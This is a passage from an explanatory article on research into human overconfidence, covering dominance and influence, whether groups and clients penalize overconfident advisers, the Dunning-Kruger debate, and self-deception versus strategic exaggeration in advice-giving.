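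In between, they tested whether dominant people are confident about everything. A group of 150 students saw 60 adjectives, then took a surprise memory test and rated how sure they were of each answer. Dominance had no link with confidence in memory (0.05). So dominant people's extra confidence seems to be specific to decisions. That may make it more useful for winning influence, since groups mostly look to leaders for decisions.

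These findings call for some caution, partly because the researchers did not preregister the studies (publish their plans beforehand). One of the statements on the dominance questionnaire is "I feel confident when directing the activities of others", so some overlap with confidence ratings is unsurprising. The researchers had also expected dominant people to answer faster, which would have explained how others pick up on their confidence, but found no sign of this. The participants never worked in groups, so the data do not show that their confidence won them anything. A University of Kent press statement, *Socially dominant individuals are more confident but not necessarily more competent*, compares dominant people with those "of a lower social status", but the researchers did not measure anyone's status.

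### Respect or force

People can also gain influence without seeming competent. Researchers who study rank distinguish prestige, which people earn through skill and helpfulness, from dominance, which here includes intimidation and manipulation. Cheng and colleagues (2013) found that both bring influence in groups. If overconfident people rely on dominance, their teammates may give way to them without believing they are competent.

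Intimidation is unlikely to fully explain why dominant group members are rated as more competent, because Anderson and Kilduff's outside observers, who had nothing to fear from them, also rated them that way. But intimidation could still add to the effect inside a group. Mayoral and colleagues argue that overconfident people's status must have another source besides perceived competence, partly because they keep some of it even after others learn how they really performed. In two of their four studies, overconfident people leaned towards dominance rather than prestige. One of these was a field study of supervisors and their subordinates, in which overconfidence indirectly predicted, through dominance, the advancement that supervisors expected. Those expectations may not match who later got promoted.

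The two routes may also be hard to separate in practice. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2024) found seven distinct combinations of virtue, competence and dominance among workers in survey data from 537 people, and confirmed them in a separate sample of 988 full-time US workers. A forceful colleague may also be capable, and studies that examine one trait at a time will tend to miss this.

### Interviews, promotions and top jobs

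More depends on first impressions in hiring than in laboratory groups that break up after an hour, because an interviewer's impression can decide someone's income. In *The Social Advantage of Miscalibrated Individuals*, Belmi, Neale and colleagues (2020) asked whether overconfidence helps people from richer and better-educated families keep their advantage. More than 150,000 small-business owners applying for loans in Mexico played a picture-matching game and then estimated how they compared with other players. Those with more education, more income or a higher opinion of their own social class overestimated their standing more.

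In another of their studies, 236 students at the University of Virginia took a trivia quiz and guessed how they ranked. A week later they returned for a videotaped mock job interview, and more than 900 people recruited online each watched one of the videos. Students from higher social classes did no better on the quiz but thought they had, and the viewers took their overconfidence for competence. The experimenters didn't assign social class, so the higher-class students may also have come across well for other reasons, such as accent or practice at interviews.

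The same pattern appears with real candidates. Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, in *Playing the trump card*, followed candidates for an advertised leadership post and found that the human resources consultants who assessed them were more likely to recommend the overconfident ones. In a second study, people gave a five-minute job talk to an expert panel. Overconfidence protected them from stress, and they gave better talks as a result. The panel was therefore judging a real difference in skill, but giving a job talk is only part of most jobs.

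Overconfident people may also win more promotions because they are more likely to apply. Mayoral and colleagues gave 155 online workers a knowledge quiz to measure overconfidence, then offered them the chance to apply for a leader's role in later studies. The role paid double, but only 5% of candidates would be selected, and the rest would not be paid for the selection tests, which took about 30 minutes. The more overconfident workers were more eager to apply. If half of a firm's staff are overconfident, and 60% of them apply for promotion compared with 30% of their colleagues, two thirds of the applicants will be overconfident. A manager who chooses among the applicants at random will then give overconfident staff two thirds of the promotions on average.

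This matters for the gap between men and women in senior jobs, because men are on average more overconfident. In *The emergence of male leadership in competitive environments* (2012), Reuben, Rey-Biel and colleagues had groups choose a leader to compete for them in a task that everyone had done before. Groups picked women much less often than the women's past results warranted. The researchers considered several explanations, including that men exaggerated more to their group, and concluded that the main cause was men's overconfidence about their own past results.

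Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Top Jobs*, used a British study that has followed people born in 1970 since childhood. They measured overconfidence by comparing people's scores on ability tests with their own opinions of their abilities. Men's greater overconfidence accounted for 5 to 11% of the gender gap in top jobs in mid-career, so other causes explain most of the gap. The estimate also doesn't show whether overconfidence helped men by leading them to apply more often or by impressing their employers.

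Whether organisations lose by promoting overconfident people depends on how well those people manage. In an experiment with 555 people, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues randomly assigned managers to teams of three, where they divided up the work, monitored progress and kept the others motivated. According to *Overconfidence undermines leadership effectiveness* (2024), a summary by IZA, the labour economics institute that published the paper, people who were eager to manage did worse than managers appointed at random. The eager managers tended to overrate their abilities, especially their social skills. Choosing managers by their scores on tests of reasoning and economic decision-making produced much better results. However, people can want to lead without being overconfident, and solving puzzles in a laboratory is a narrow kind of management.

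## Are the overconfident punished once their record is known?

Groups often give a confident member status before they have seen what that person can do. If they withdrew that status once the person's project failed or answer proved wrong, overconfidence would bring only a short-lived gain. Researchers who tested whether this happens got conflicting results. People penalized overconfident witnesses and job applicants, but not overconfident group members.

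### Witnesses, applicants and groups

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a 2007 study by Tenney and colleagues in which participants judged two witnesses to a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

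The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it was still relevant to how much the witness could be trusted. Suppose a juror hears a witness say "I'm certain" and thinks the witness is equally likely to be careful or a bluffer. Careful witnesses say "certain" only when they are 95% likely to be right, and otherwise say "I think so". Bluffers say "certain" about everything and are right 60% of the time. To the juror, "certain" means a 77.5% chance of being right. If the witness then turns out to be wrong about something they were certain of, the chance that they are careful drops from 50% to 11%, and the chance that they are right when they say "certain" about the accident drops to 64%. A witness who got the same detail wrong after saying "I think so" cannot be a bluffer, so if she says "certain" about the accident, she has a 95% chance of being right.

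In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between two opposing witnesses to an accident. Credibility depended on the witnesses' calibration and on whether they had good reason for their beliefs, not on confidence or accuracy alone. For example, a driver might swear that a crash happened at ten past three because a nearby church clock showed that time, not realizing the clock had stopped. He would be wrong, but he would have a better reason to be sure than a driver who guessed.

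Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) found in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* that people preferred overconfident job applicants to modest ones until they learned that the overconfident ones had exaggerated a crucial skill. People then passed over the overconfident applicants, even though they were as skilled as the others.

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found no penalty for overconfidence in three studies. They measured people's overconfidence in groups or created it experimentally, and those who displayed confidence gained higher status at first. Even after the others received clear, objective information about how everyone had performed, the overconfident people did not end up with lower status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

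### Four advisers, right or wrong

Sah and colleagues suspected that whether people punish overconfident advisers depends on how easily they can see the advisers' records. In their weight-guessing task, an adviser could be right about somebody's weight while being only 30% sure. That can't happen with a yes-or-no question, where being 30% sure of "yes" means being 70% sure of "no". The researchers could therefore create four advisers, one for each combination of sure or unsure and right or wrong.

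In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, each had one of these advisers. They saw the real weight after each of the first five photographs. The accurate advisers were right all five times, and the inaccurate ones missed by 20 to 40 pounds every time. At the end, participants rated their adviser on qualities such as competence and reliability. The table shows their average ratings, along with those from participants in the second study who also got free feedback:

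| Adviser | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Sure and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Participants rated the sure but wrong adviser lowest both times. Sounding sure lowered the inaccurate advisers' ratings by about 0.6 points, but raised the accurate ones' by only 0.33 in the first study and 0.14 in the second (a gap that could easily be chance). An adviser who cares only about ratings should therefore sound sure only if their chance of being right is above about 65% on the first study's figures, or 81% on the second's. These thresholds are rough, because real advisers are seldom right or wrong five times in a row.

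Participants rated inaccurate advisers lower when they were confident than when they were unsure, but did not clearly follow the confident ones any less. In the first study, the average weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and stated confidence made no clear difference.

The 0.54 may also be too high. Sah and colleagues measured how far participants moved but not in which direction, so someone who moved away from a discredited adviser also counted as persuaded. Still, accuracy had a lasting effect. For five more photographs, every adviser gave correct advice without a confidence figure, and participants saw no results. Those whose adviser had been wrong earlier still gave the advice less weight.

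The second study had 377 participants and varied the feedback. With free feedback, the results were much the same as in the first study. Without feedback, people relied on stated confidence. A third group of 126 could buy feedback before each of the five photographs for one lottery ticket, and they could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

Most people never paid to check their adviser's advice. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% checked at least once, compared with 35% of those with a sure one. On average, people checked unsure advisers 1.58 times out of five and sure advisers 0.63 times. Whether the adviser was right had no effect on how often people checked, so about two in three clients of a sure adviser who was wrong every time would never have found out.

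The people who skipped the check were not necessarily lazy. Suppose an adviser is either always right or always wrong. A participant who puts everything on the adviser's answer earns two tickets if it is right and loses one if it is wrong, under the scoring rule that Sah and colleagues describe. One who relies on their own guess, spread evenly over four weight bands that include the right one, earns about 0.3. Buying feedback on the first photograph shows them which to do on the other four:

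| Chance that the adviser is always right | Average gain from one check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3 tickets | 1 ticket |
| 30% | 2.0 tickets | 1 ticket |

People who presume that advisers' confidence is calibrated have reason to check the unsure adviser but not the sure one. They will therefore rarely test confident advisers, for whom the presumption matters most.

Participants who never checked gave sure advisers a weight of 0.83 and unsure ones 0.42. Those who checked at least once gave both about the same weight (0.67 and 0.68), but gave accurate advisers more weight (0.91) than inaccurate ones (0.50). Participants chose whether to check, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, people who care more about the task may be more likely both to buy feedback and to ignore a sure tone.

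The non-checkers gave accurate and inaccurate advisers nearly the same low credibility rating (2.98 and 2.94), but were still much more influenced by confident advisers than by unsure ones.

### Confidence as a commitment

Listeners who lose trust in a confident speaker may be penalizing a broken commitment as well as updating their opinion of that person's judgment. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues note that speakers can abuse communication, so listeners need a reason to accept what they hear. One reason is that the speaker has committed to the message, meaning they are willing to accept a loss of reputation or a more direct penalty if it proves unreliable. Vullioud and colleagues suggest that people commit themselves more when they speak more confidently.

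On this view, confidence works like the guarantee on a washing machine. Manufacturers of bad machines have a reason not to offer long guarantees, because they would have to pay for the repairs. Suppose sounding certain earns an adviser an extra $100 per claim, and each mistake a client discovers costs the adviser $500. A skilled adviser is wrong 5% of the time and an unskilled one 40%. If clients check every claim, the average loss is $25 per claim for the skilled adviser and $200 for the unskilled one, so only the skilled adviser gains by sounding certain. If clients check one claim in three, the unskilled adviser's average loss falls to about $67, and both advisers gain by sounding certain.

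The commitment account and the calibration account both predict that confident errors reduce trust, but their predictions differ when the speaker is not to blame. On the commitment account, confidence is a promise, like a guarantee that a manufacturer honours even if the fault was not its own, so the driver misled by the stopped clock should lose trust. If listeners are only judging how well he weighs evidence, as the calibration account holds, they should mostly forgive him.

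Either way, a speaker can avoid the cost by giving the impression of certainty without promising anything.

### Confidence that a speaker can deny

Tenney and colleagues (2019) noticed that the conflicting studies had looked at different kinds of confidence. The witnesses and job applicants had expressed their confidence in words. In the groups that Kennedy, Anderson and Moore studied, people mostly showed confidence through their manner, and when the researchers created that confidence themselves, they used tone of voice and posture.

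Listeners can check a claim like "I did better than most people" against the speaker's score. A loud voice is harder to hold against someone, because nobody can tell whether the speaker was 60% or 95% sure, or about what. Someone who has only implied something can plausibly deny having claimed it.

In the first of their five experiments, 444 online participants looked at photographs of faces and guessed the emotions. Each participant then had to choose one of two partners for a later round with prize money, in which their two scores would be averaged. Half of the participants read statements from the candidates. The confident candidate wrote that he had done better than the vast majority, and the cautious one wrote that he had probably scored below average.

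The other half watched 30-second videos in which the candidates talked only about themselves, for example where they came from. The confident one sat back with his arms spread over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants chose a partner, learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

Tenney and colleagues repeated the experiment with women as candidates. In the second experiment, students either interviewed the confident and cautious candidates in person for a minute each or read their statements. They later learned that both candidates had scored about average.

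| Candidates | How they showed confidence | Chose the confident one before seeing scores | Chose the confident one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Written statement | 68% | 40% |
| Men | Manner, on video | 69% | 67% |
| Women | Written statement | 69% | 38% |
| Women | Manner, on video | 71% | 66% |
| Men (students choosing) | Written statement | 60% | 37% |
| Men (students choosing) | Manner, in person | 66% | 65% |

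At first, people were equally attracted to the candidate who expressed confidence in writing and the one who only acted confident. Once the scores were out, most people dropped the first candidate, but hardly anyone dropped the second. Another 201 people did the same with a different task, guessing ages from photographs, with similar results.

The ratings don't clearly show that people punished the written boast more severely, although the percentages suggest it. In the first experiment, participants rated how much they wanted each candidate as a partner, from 1 to 6. The confident man ended up with almost the same rating whether he had boasted in writing (2.80) or only looked confident (2.82). The difference was in his cautious rival's rating, which stayed at 3.19 when the rival had written that he had probably done badly but fell from 3.07 to 2.45 when he had only looked timid.

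The women's ratings followed the same pattern. People seem to have rewarded the candidate who correctly predicted a poor score as much as they punished the one who boasted. The written boast clearly lowered the boaster's rating more only in the students' experiment, where it fell from 4.39 to 3.50, compared with a fall from 4.74 to 4.33. Someone who boasts in writing may therefore do worst when people can compare them with a rival who admitted doubt.

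In the third experiment, after the poor scores came out, both candidates said they had expected them and had never been confident. Participants rated how credible this denial was and how much they trusted the candidate. On a six-point scale, the confident candidate averaged 3.63 if he had only acted confident and 2.33 if he had put his confidence in writing.

Another possible explanation was that people find a confident manner so attractive that they forgive overconfidence. In the fourth experiment, everyone watched the same 20-second videos of two men answering questions on a tablet, one nodding and tapping smoothly, the other hesitating. The researchers told half the participants that the men were taking the emotion test, and the other half that the men were rating products online.

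Before the scores came out, 83% of the first group and 77% of the second chose the confident man. Afterwards, 47% and 63% did. The drop was larger in the first group, so people don't simply forgive a confident manner. Confidence lost its advantage when viewers could connect it with a test that the man had done badly on, but it didn't become a real disadvantage, since 47% is close to an even split.

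The fifth experiment most resembles ordinary advice. In it, 302 students played managers and watched five-second clips of two advisers, who each made two business decisions. One adviser sounded confident about both decisions, and the other about only one. The students then learned that each adviser had made one good decision and one very bad one. Some students watched with sound, so they could connect the adviser's manner with each decision. Others also read how confident each adviser said he was. A third group watched without sound, so they saw a confident man but could not tell what he was confident about.

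| What the students had | Thought the confident adviser better, before outcomes | Thought the confident adviser better, after | Would believe him on a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and written confidence | 71% | 42% | 32% |
| Sound only | 83% | 45% | 38% |
| Silent video | 73% | 56% | 57% |

The difference is clearest in the last column. Students who could connect one adviser's confidence with a failed decision mostly believed the other adviser next time. Those who had watched in silence slightly preferred the confident adviser, though the margin could be due to chance.

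Students who watched the silent clips still thought the confident adviser was surer of his decisions than the cautious one (4.91 against 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they did not hold his confidence against him when he turned out to be wrong. This fits the idea of deniability, although real clients can usually hear their advisers.

Whether people can later deny what they conveyed does not depend only on whether they used words or gestures. Someone who nods in answer to a direct question has given an answer. A driver who asks a police officer if there is some way to take care of the ticket on the spot has hinted at a bribe without offering one. Tenney and colleagues add that people can also protect a stated claim by attacking those who report the error, for example by calling the test inaccurate.

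The participants all judged strangers they had seen for a minute at most. Coworkers who know how a person usually talks might notice when that person's confident manner is out of proportion, though Tenney and colleagues did not test this. The confident candidates on video also said nothing about the test, so they may not have been overconfident about it.

### Exaggerations too small to notice

Sah and colleagues' advisers were 95% sure and always wrong, which is hard to miss. Overconfidence is harder for clients to notice in an adviser who is right fairly often but always claims a little too much. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, tested whether people correct for this. Sixty people recruited online watched two fictional advisers guess 120 times which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. Each adviser marked how sure they were on a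 sliding scale, and then the right answer appeared. Every 30 rounds, the participants saw a summary of each adviser's accuracy and confidence.

The participants then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures. The advisers disagreed every time, so each bet meant choosing whom to believe. In the main test, both advisers were equally accurate, but for half of the participants, one was calibrated and the other was overconfident by about 15 points. If the overconfident adviser says "85%" and the calibrated one says "75%", someone who has learned their habits should subtract 15 points from the 85% to get 70%, and follow the calibrated adviser.

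On average, participants did not make this correction and believed whoever sounded surer, although individuals varied widely. The other participants had a calibrated adviser and an underconfident one, whose figures they should have raised. Instead, they slightly favoured the calibrated adviser even when the two sounded equally sure.

Participants did notice accuracy. In a separate block where the advisers were equally confident but one was right more often, participants shifted towards the more accurate adviser by about 13 points, close to the ideal of 15, and 90% wanted that adviser as a future partner. But when they chose between a calibrated adviser and an equally accurate overconfident one, 60% picked the overconfident one, which is close enough to half to be chance.

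So participants could track who was right more often, but not who claimed too much, even after 120 rounds of free feedback. Similarly, in Sah and colleagues' studies, accuracy changed how far people followed an adviser, but misplaced confidence did not.

The participants' confidence also closely followed their chosen adviser's, and they ignored how sure the other adviser was of the opposite answer. A client who repeats an exaggerated forecast to a friend would then pass on the exaggeration too.

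Stanciu and Fiser ask for a replication before anyone draws firm conclusions, which is reasonable with about 30 people in each condition. They also point out that their advisers had no motive to exaggerate. People who know that two advisers are competing for their business might examine each one's claims more closely.

### When punishment happens

An adviser can lose credit for misplaced confidence only if the claim is definite enough to be wrong, the client sees how it turned out, and checking is easy. Weather forecasts meet all three conditions, because anyone who heard "90% chance of rain" will know by evening whether it rained. Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to backfire for weather and sports forecasters.

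They expect much less punishment for management consultants and political candidates, whose predictions are often too vague, too conditional and too long-term to check. A consultant who says that a reorganisation will leave the firm "well placed for growth" has said almost nothing that can be tested. If profits fall three years later, the consultant can say that they would have fallen further without the reorganisation.

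An adviser can escape punishment if even one condition fails, so punishment can be rare even when each condition holds fairly often. Suppose an adviser makes 100 mistakes while sounding sure. Suppose also that half of the claims were definite enough to be shown wrong, and that the client could find out what happened in half of those cases. If 35% of clients check, the share who checked a sure adviser at least once in Sah and colleagues' experiment, the adviser is punished for about nine of the 100 mistakes.

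## Do overconfident advisers believe what they say?

A consultant whose reorganisation failed may have believed what they promised or known it was inflated. The client loses the same money either way, but the remedy is different. Better training or feedback could help a consultant who honestly misjudged the plan, while one who was bluffing needs an incentive to stop.

Researchers have offered three main explanations for unfounded confidence. People may not know the limits of their ability, they may have talked themselves into a belief that helps them persuade others, or they may be exaggerating on purpose. Each explanation implies something different about what the adviser privately thinks:

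| Explanation | Does the adviser believe the claim? | Effect of having someone to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of one's limits | Yes | None |
| Self-deception | Yes | Private belief and public claim both rise |
| Strategy | Not fully | Only the public claim rises |

To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know what people privately believe. This is hard to find out, because someone answering a researcher's question also has an audience. Several of the experiments below therefore pay people for accurate private answers.

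### Not knowing one's own limits

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people who are bad at something often cannot tell, because doing it well and spotting mistakes take the same knowledge. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar may write a sentence that breaks it, reread the sentence and see nothing wrong.

Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell students tests of humour, logic and grammar. For humour, 65 students rated 30 jokes, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of seven professional comedians, after dropping an eighth whose taste did not match the others'. Students then estimated their percentile, where 50 is average. Across the four studies, students in the lowest-scoring quarter were at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Students in the top quarter placed themselves too low.

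In the second study, 45 students answered 20 questions from a guide to the law school entrance test. On average, the bottom quarter got 9.6 right and thought they had got 14.2, while the top quarter got 16.9 right and thought they had got 14.0. The students' estimates therefore didn't distinguish the best from the worst. In the other studies, estimates rose somewhat with ability, so the popular version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least able feel surest of all, is wrong.

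Critics think much of the effect is statistical. People know their own rank only roughly, so those at the very bottom will on average guess nearer the middle, because they have almost no room to guess lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If people also tend to think they are above average, the error will be large at the bottom and small at the top.

A version of Moore and Healy's formula shows how this works. Let every student, good or bad, start out believing that they are at the 70th percentile, and give that belief 70% of the weight and their actual rank only 30%:

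estimated percentile = 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × actual percentile

The last column below shows how students in Kruger and Dunning's fourth study, which had 140 participants, rated their logical ability:

| Students | Actual percentile | Formula | Students' own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 13 | 53 | 55 |
| Everyone | 50 | 64 | 64 |
| Top quarter | 90 | 76 | 76 |

The match shows that the famous pattern can appear even if weak students judge themselves by the same rule as strong ones. It does not prove that students think this way, because the 70 and the 0.3 were chosen to fit.

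Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that regression alone should produce errors of similar size at both ends, whereas the bottom quarter's error was nearly four times the top quarter's. That reply fails if people also think they are above average, because the errors are then unequal. The formula in the table is off by 40 points at the bottom and 14 at the top.

Their other reply is stronger. In the fourth study, students attempted ten logic puzzles, and half of them then read a short lesson on how to solve such puzzles. Everyone then reviewed their own answers. The 19 low scorers who had the lesson lowered their average estimate of how many puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, close to the bottom quarter's actual average of 0.3. The 18 low scorers who had spent the time on something else raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression cannot explain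 why one group's estimates fell, because nobody's score had changed.

The lesson shows that these students missed their mistakes because they lacked knowledge, but not that weak performers are also worse at using the knowledge they have. Researchers now disagree mostly about that second claim. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argued that regression to the mean and the above-average tendency together explain most of the findings. Robert McIntosh and colleagues concluded in 2022 that unskilled people lack information but monitor themselves as well as skilled people do. Others found that poor performers are somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though perhaps not by enough to produce the whole effect. Many critics accept that low performers overrate themselves and dispute only the reason.

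On either account, weak advisers believe what they say, so this dispute matters less for advice than it might seem. Kruger and Dunning's finding about judging other people may matter more. They asked students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters of the grammar study to grade five classmates' tests. The grades the top students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. People usually seek advice on subjects they know little about, so they resemble the bottom students when they judge an adviser.

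Lack of skill does not always lead to overconfidence. Kruger and Dunning noted that a golfer who knows all about club selection still notices when the ball lands on the bonnet of a parked car, and that hardly anyone who speaks no Slovenian believes they can translate Slovenian proverbs. The problem arises among people who know enough to produce an answer but not enough to check it, such as someone who has read two books on investing.

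### Convincing oneself first

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued in 2011 that people deceive others better when they have first deceived themselves. A job applicant who doubts her ability has to keep the doubt out of her face and voice throughout an interview, while one who sincerely overrates herself has nothing to hide. If the argument is right, people's private confidence should rise when they have someone to persuade, and this should make them more persuasive.

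Schwardmann and van der Weele tested both predictions in *Deception and self-deception* (2019). People took an intelligence test, and some learned that they could profit by persuading "employers" that they had done well. A control group had no such opportunity. Before anyone met an employer, all participants privately judged how likely they were to be among the top two in their group.

Participants' pay depended partly on this private judgment. They named the probability at which they would be equally happy with two bets, one that paid a prize with that probability and one that paid the same prize if they were in the top two. In the standard version of this procedure, a computer then draws a probability at random and gives each person whichever bet their answer favours, so people do best by answering honestly. If a woman thinks her chance is 60% but says 80%, and the computer draws 70%, she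 will be betting on herself at 60% when she could have had a 70% chance of the same prize.

Even so, the people who expected to persuade someone were more overconfident than the control group. This is the best evidence for self-deception, because participants answered in private and would have lost money by exaggerating. Schwardmann and van der Weele then gave participants unreliable feedback, which raised or lowered their confidence partly by luck. Higher confidence made them more persuasive when they met the employers.

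Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), a team that includes von Hippel, found the same two effects and a way people might fool themselves. When participants could gather information about their own performance, those who expected to persuade others searched in ways that tended to bring good news. An adviser might do something similar by phoning the clients who are likely to be pleased.

A general wish to impress others may also make people overconfident. In *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, Anderson and colleagues measured people's desire for status in Study 5 and changed it experimentally in Study 6. In both studies, people who wanted status more were more overconfident. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (Mayiwar and colleagues, 2026) repeated Study 5 as a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before data collection. People one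 standard deviation higher in desire for status were 0.19 standard deviations higher in overconfidence. With a different measure of desire for status, the difference was 0.31.

The link between wanting status and being overconfident is therefore real but modest. It doesn't show whether overconfident people believe what they say, because someone who wants status has as much reason to bluff as to fool themselves. The replication covers only Study 5, which measured the wish for status and so cannot show that it causes overconfidence. The case for a causal effect still rests on Study 6.

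### Debaters who come to believe their side

Competitive debaters, like lawyers and salespeople, do not choose which side they argue. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) used this to study self-persuasion outside the laboratory, with a survey of 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers assign sides at random and give teams 15 minutes to prepare, so any difference in opinion between the two sides must come from the assignment or from chance.

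Just before each debate, the debaters judged how likely certain factual claims were to be true. One claim, for a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. The debaters also judged how likely their side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion, which measures faith in the case rather than in their own speaking. The researchers paid them for accuracy.

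Debaters tended to believe the facts that suited their side, and they overrated its chances of winning. On each measure, opposing sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, a typical debater arguing for the motion rated the case for it more highly than about 60% of those arguing against it did, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was only about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies, and there was little sign of self-persuasion in how debaters divided money between charities, the third measure.

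However, neither an hour of hearing the other side's arguments nor a prize of €50 instead of €5 for accuracy reduced the effect by a statistically significant amount. More experienced and successful debaters distorted the facts less, but overrated their side's chances just as much.

It's less clear that the debaters were deceiving themselves in von Hippel and Trivers's sense. They put more effort into finding arguments for their own side and apparently didn't allow for how one-sided their preparation was. A juror who hears only the prosecution can make the same mistake without any motive to persuade. But adjudicators gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side, so believing the case does seem to help. An adviser who has spent a decade explaining why clients should buy property may sincerely believe it after attending mostly to one side, whatever they thought when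 they started.

### Surer in public than in private

Unlike these experiments, three of the four in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) compared what an adviser told a client with what the same adviser thought.

The earlier experiment tested whether punishment makes advisers more careful. In it, 216 online workers predicted whether each of ten stocks in turn would be above a certain price, and stated how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. Half of them were advisers, who earned a raffle ticket whenever a client paid to see their prediction. The client was really an algorithm that imitated choices made by earlier participants. Before the first result came in, it was more likely to hire confident advisers. After that, confidence affected its choice only when the adviser had been wrong, and each extra percentage point then cut the odds of being hired by 5%. An adviser who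 had been wrong at 90% confidence therefore had about a fifth of the odds of one who had been wrong at 60%.

Advisers who cared only about being hired should have sounded as unsure as possible from the second stock on. Instead, the advisers were more overconfident than people who made the same predictions in private, including in the last round. The private forecasters became less overconfident after a mistake, while the advisers did not change, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

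Van Zant concludes that advisers inflate their confidence out of habit and do not notice when it stops working. But the penalty was hard to see, because stating 14 points more confidence than average lowered an adviser's chance of being hired by only 6%, and the algorithm's choices varied a good deal. By the end, only 16 advisers had received very consistent punishment, too few to show whether such punishment would have taught them. Van Zant accepts that advisers might learn from stronger or longer feedback, but doubts that many real advisers get it.

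In the second experiment, 362 people predicted stocks as advisers and then judged the same stocks again in private, with a payment for reporting their confidence honestly. Half of them told clients the chance that "I can accurately tell you" which way the price would go. The others told clients the chance that the price would end up above or below a given level. Only the first wording draws attention to the speaker's competence, and only the advisers who used it expressed more confidence in public than in private. The two groups' private answers did not differ significantly.

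This difference also suggests that a client would get a more candid answer by asking "How likely is the price to rise?" than by asking "How confident are you in your forecast?"

Advisers might exaggerate their confidence out of kindness, since a firm answer is more useful to a client than a vague one. To test this, Van Zant had 220 people use the wording about competence, but only half of them stood to gain from being hired. That half was again surer in public than in private. The others were, if anything, slightly less sure in public, so a wish to be helpful cannot be the main reason for the exaggeration.

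In the fourth experiment, 360 participants looked at photographs of people and gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained each person's weight, but only 61% of the ranges did. Participants who could earn more by seeming expert gave slightly narrower ranges in public than in private. Their private ranges were also a little narrower than those of participants with nothing to gain. Self-deception would produce this difference, but it could also be due to chance.

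To see whether professionals do the same, Van Zant surveyed people whose jobs involve advising others, in fields such as law, finance and sales. The 94 people in the analysis each recalled two occasions when they had given advice while uncertain. 37% said they had shown more confidence than they knew was justified when a client, commission or promotion depended on seeming expert, compared with 16% when nothing like that was at stake. The answers rely on memory, and people may hold back embarrassing occasions, so the true figures could be higher.

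### Advisers whose clients ignore them

An adviser's reasons for exaggerating also change from moment to moment. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017), two advisers competed for a client who was looking for a coin in a black or a white urn. In each round, the client chose which adviser to follow. Both advisers then glimpsed a grid of black and white squares, whose proportions gave the odds for each urn, and said which urn they thought held the coin and how sure they were.

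Two theories made opposite predictions about advisers whom the client ignores. According to one, they will exaggerate, because they have little influence to lose if they are wrong and might win the client over if they are right, while the chosen adviser will be cautious. According to the other, being passed over makes people submissive, so ignored advisers will sound less sure.

Advisers generally claimed more than the grid supported. They exaggerated more when the client had ignored them, and most when they had also been doing better than their rival. The average effect of being ignored was small, and about a third of the participants were instead more confident when chosen. The client and the rival were computer programs in most sessions, but the result was similar when people played all three parts.

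Advisers learned as much from the grid when the client ignored them as when the client followed them, so a change in stated confidence looks like strategy. But the researchers did not ask advisers what they privately believed, and someone who keeps being right and keeps being passed over may really start to feel surer.

In *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence*, Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues (2020) let advisers in the same game give up some of their own pay to raise their chance of being chosen next time. Being chosen earned them nothing, but 77 of the 98 participants in the first two experiments paid at least once. They were most likely to pay when they had just been right and the client had ignored them.

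The payments were only 10 cents or 20 pence, and participants lost them only if a random draw picked that round. To check whether people were paying just because the button was there, the researchers ran a version in which payment only let participants see the client's choice. Most people in that version never paid, but the distribution of payments did not differ significantly from the first two experiments, so the check is less convincing than it first appears. If the result holds, people want influence for its own sake, and an adviser with no commission to earn may still have a motive to exaggerate. But these participants had a good reason to want attention, because the answer they were promoting was correct.

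### Which explanation fits which adviser

One adviser can be ignorant, self-deceived and strategic at once, and Van Zant's first experiment gives a rough idea of the proportions. Participants were 81% sure on average and right 53% of the time. The published correlations imply that advisers were only about 3.5 percentage points surer than private forecasters, who were about 25 points too sure. Most of the advisers' overconfidence was therefore the kind people show even without a client to impress. The participants were online workers with less at stake than a consultant pitching for a contract, so performing for clients may account for more of the overconfidence in business.

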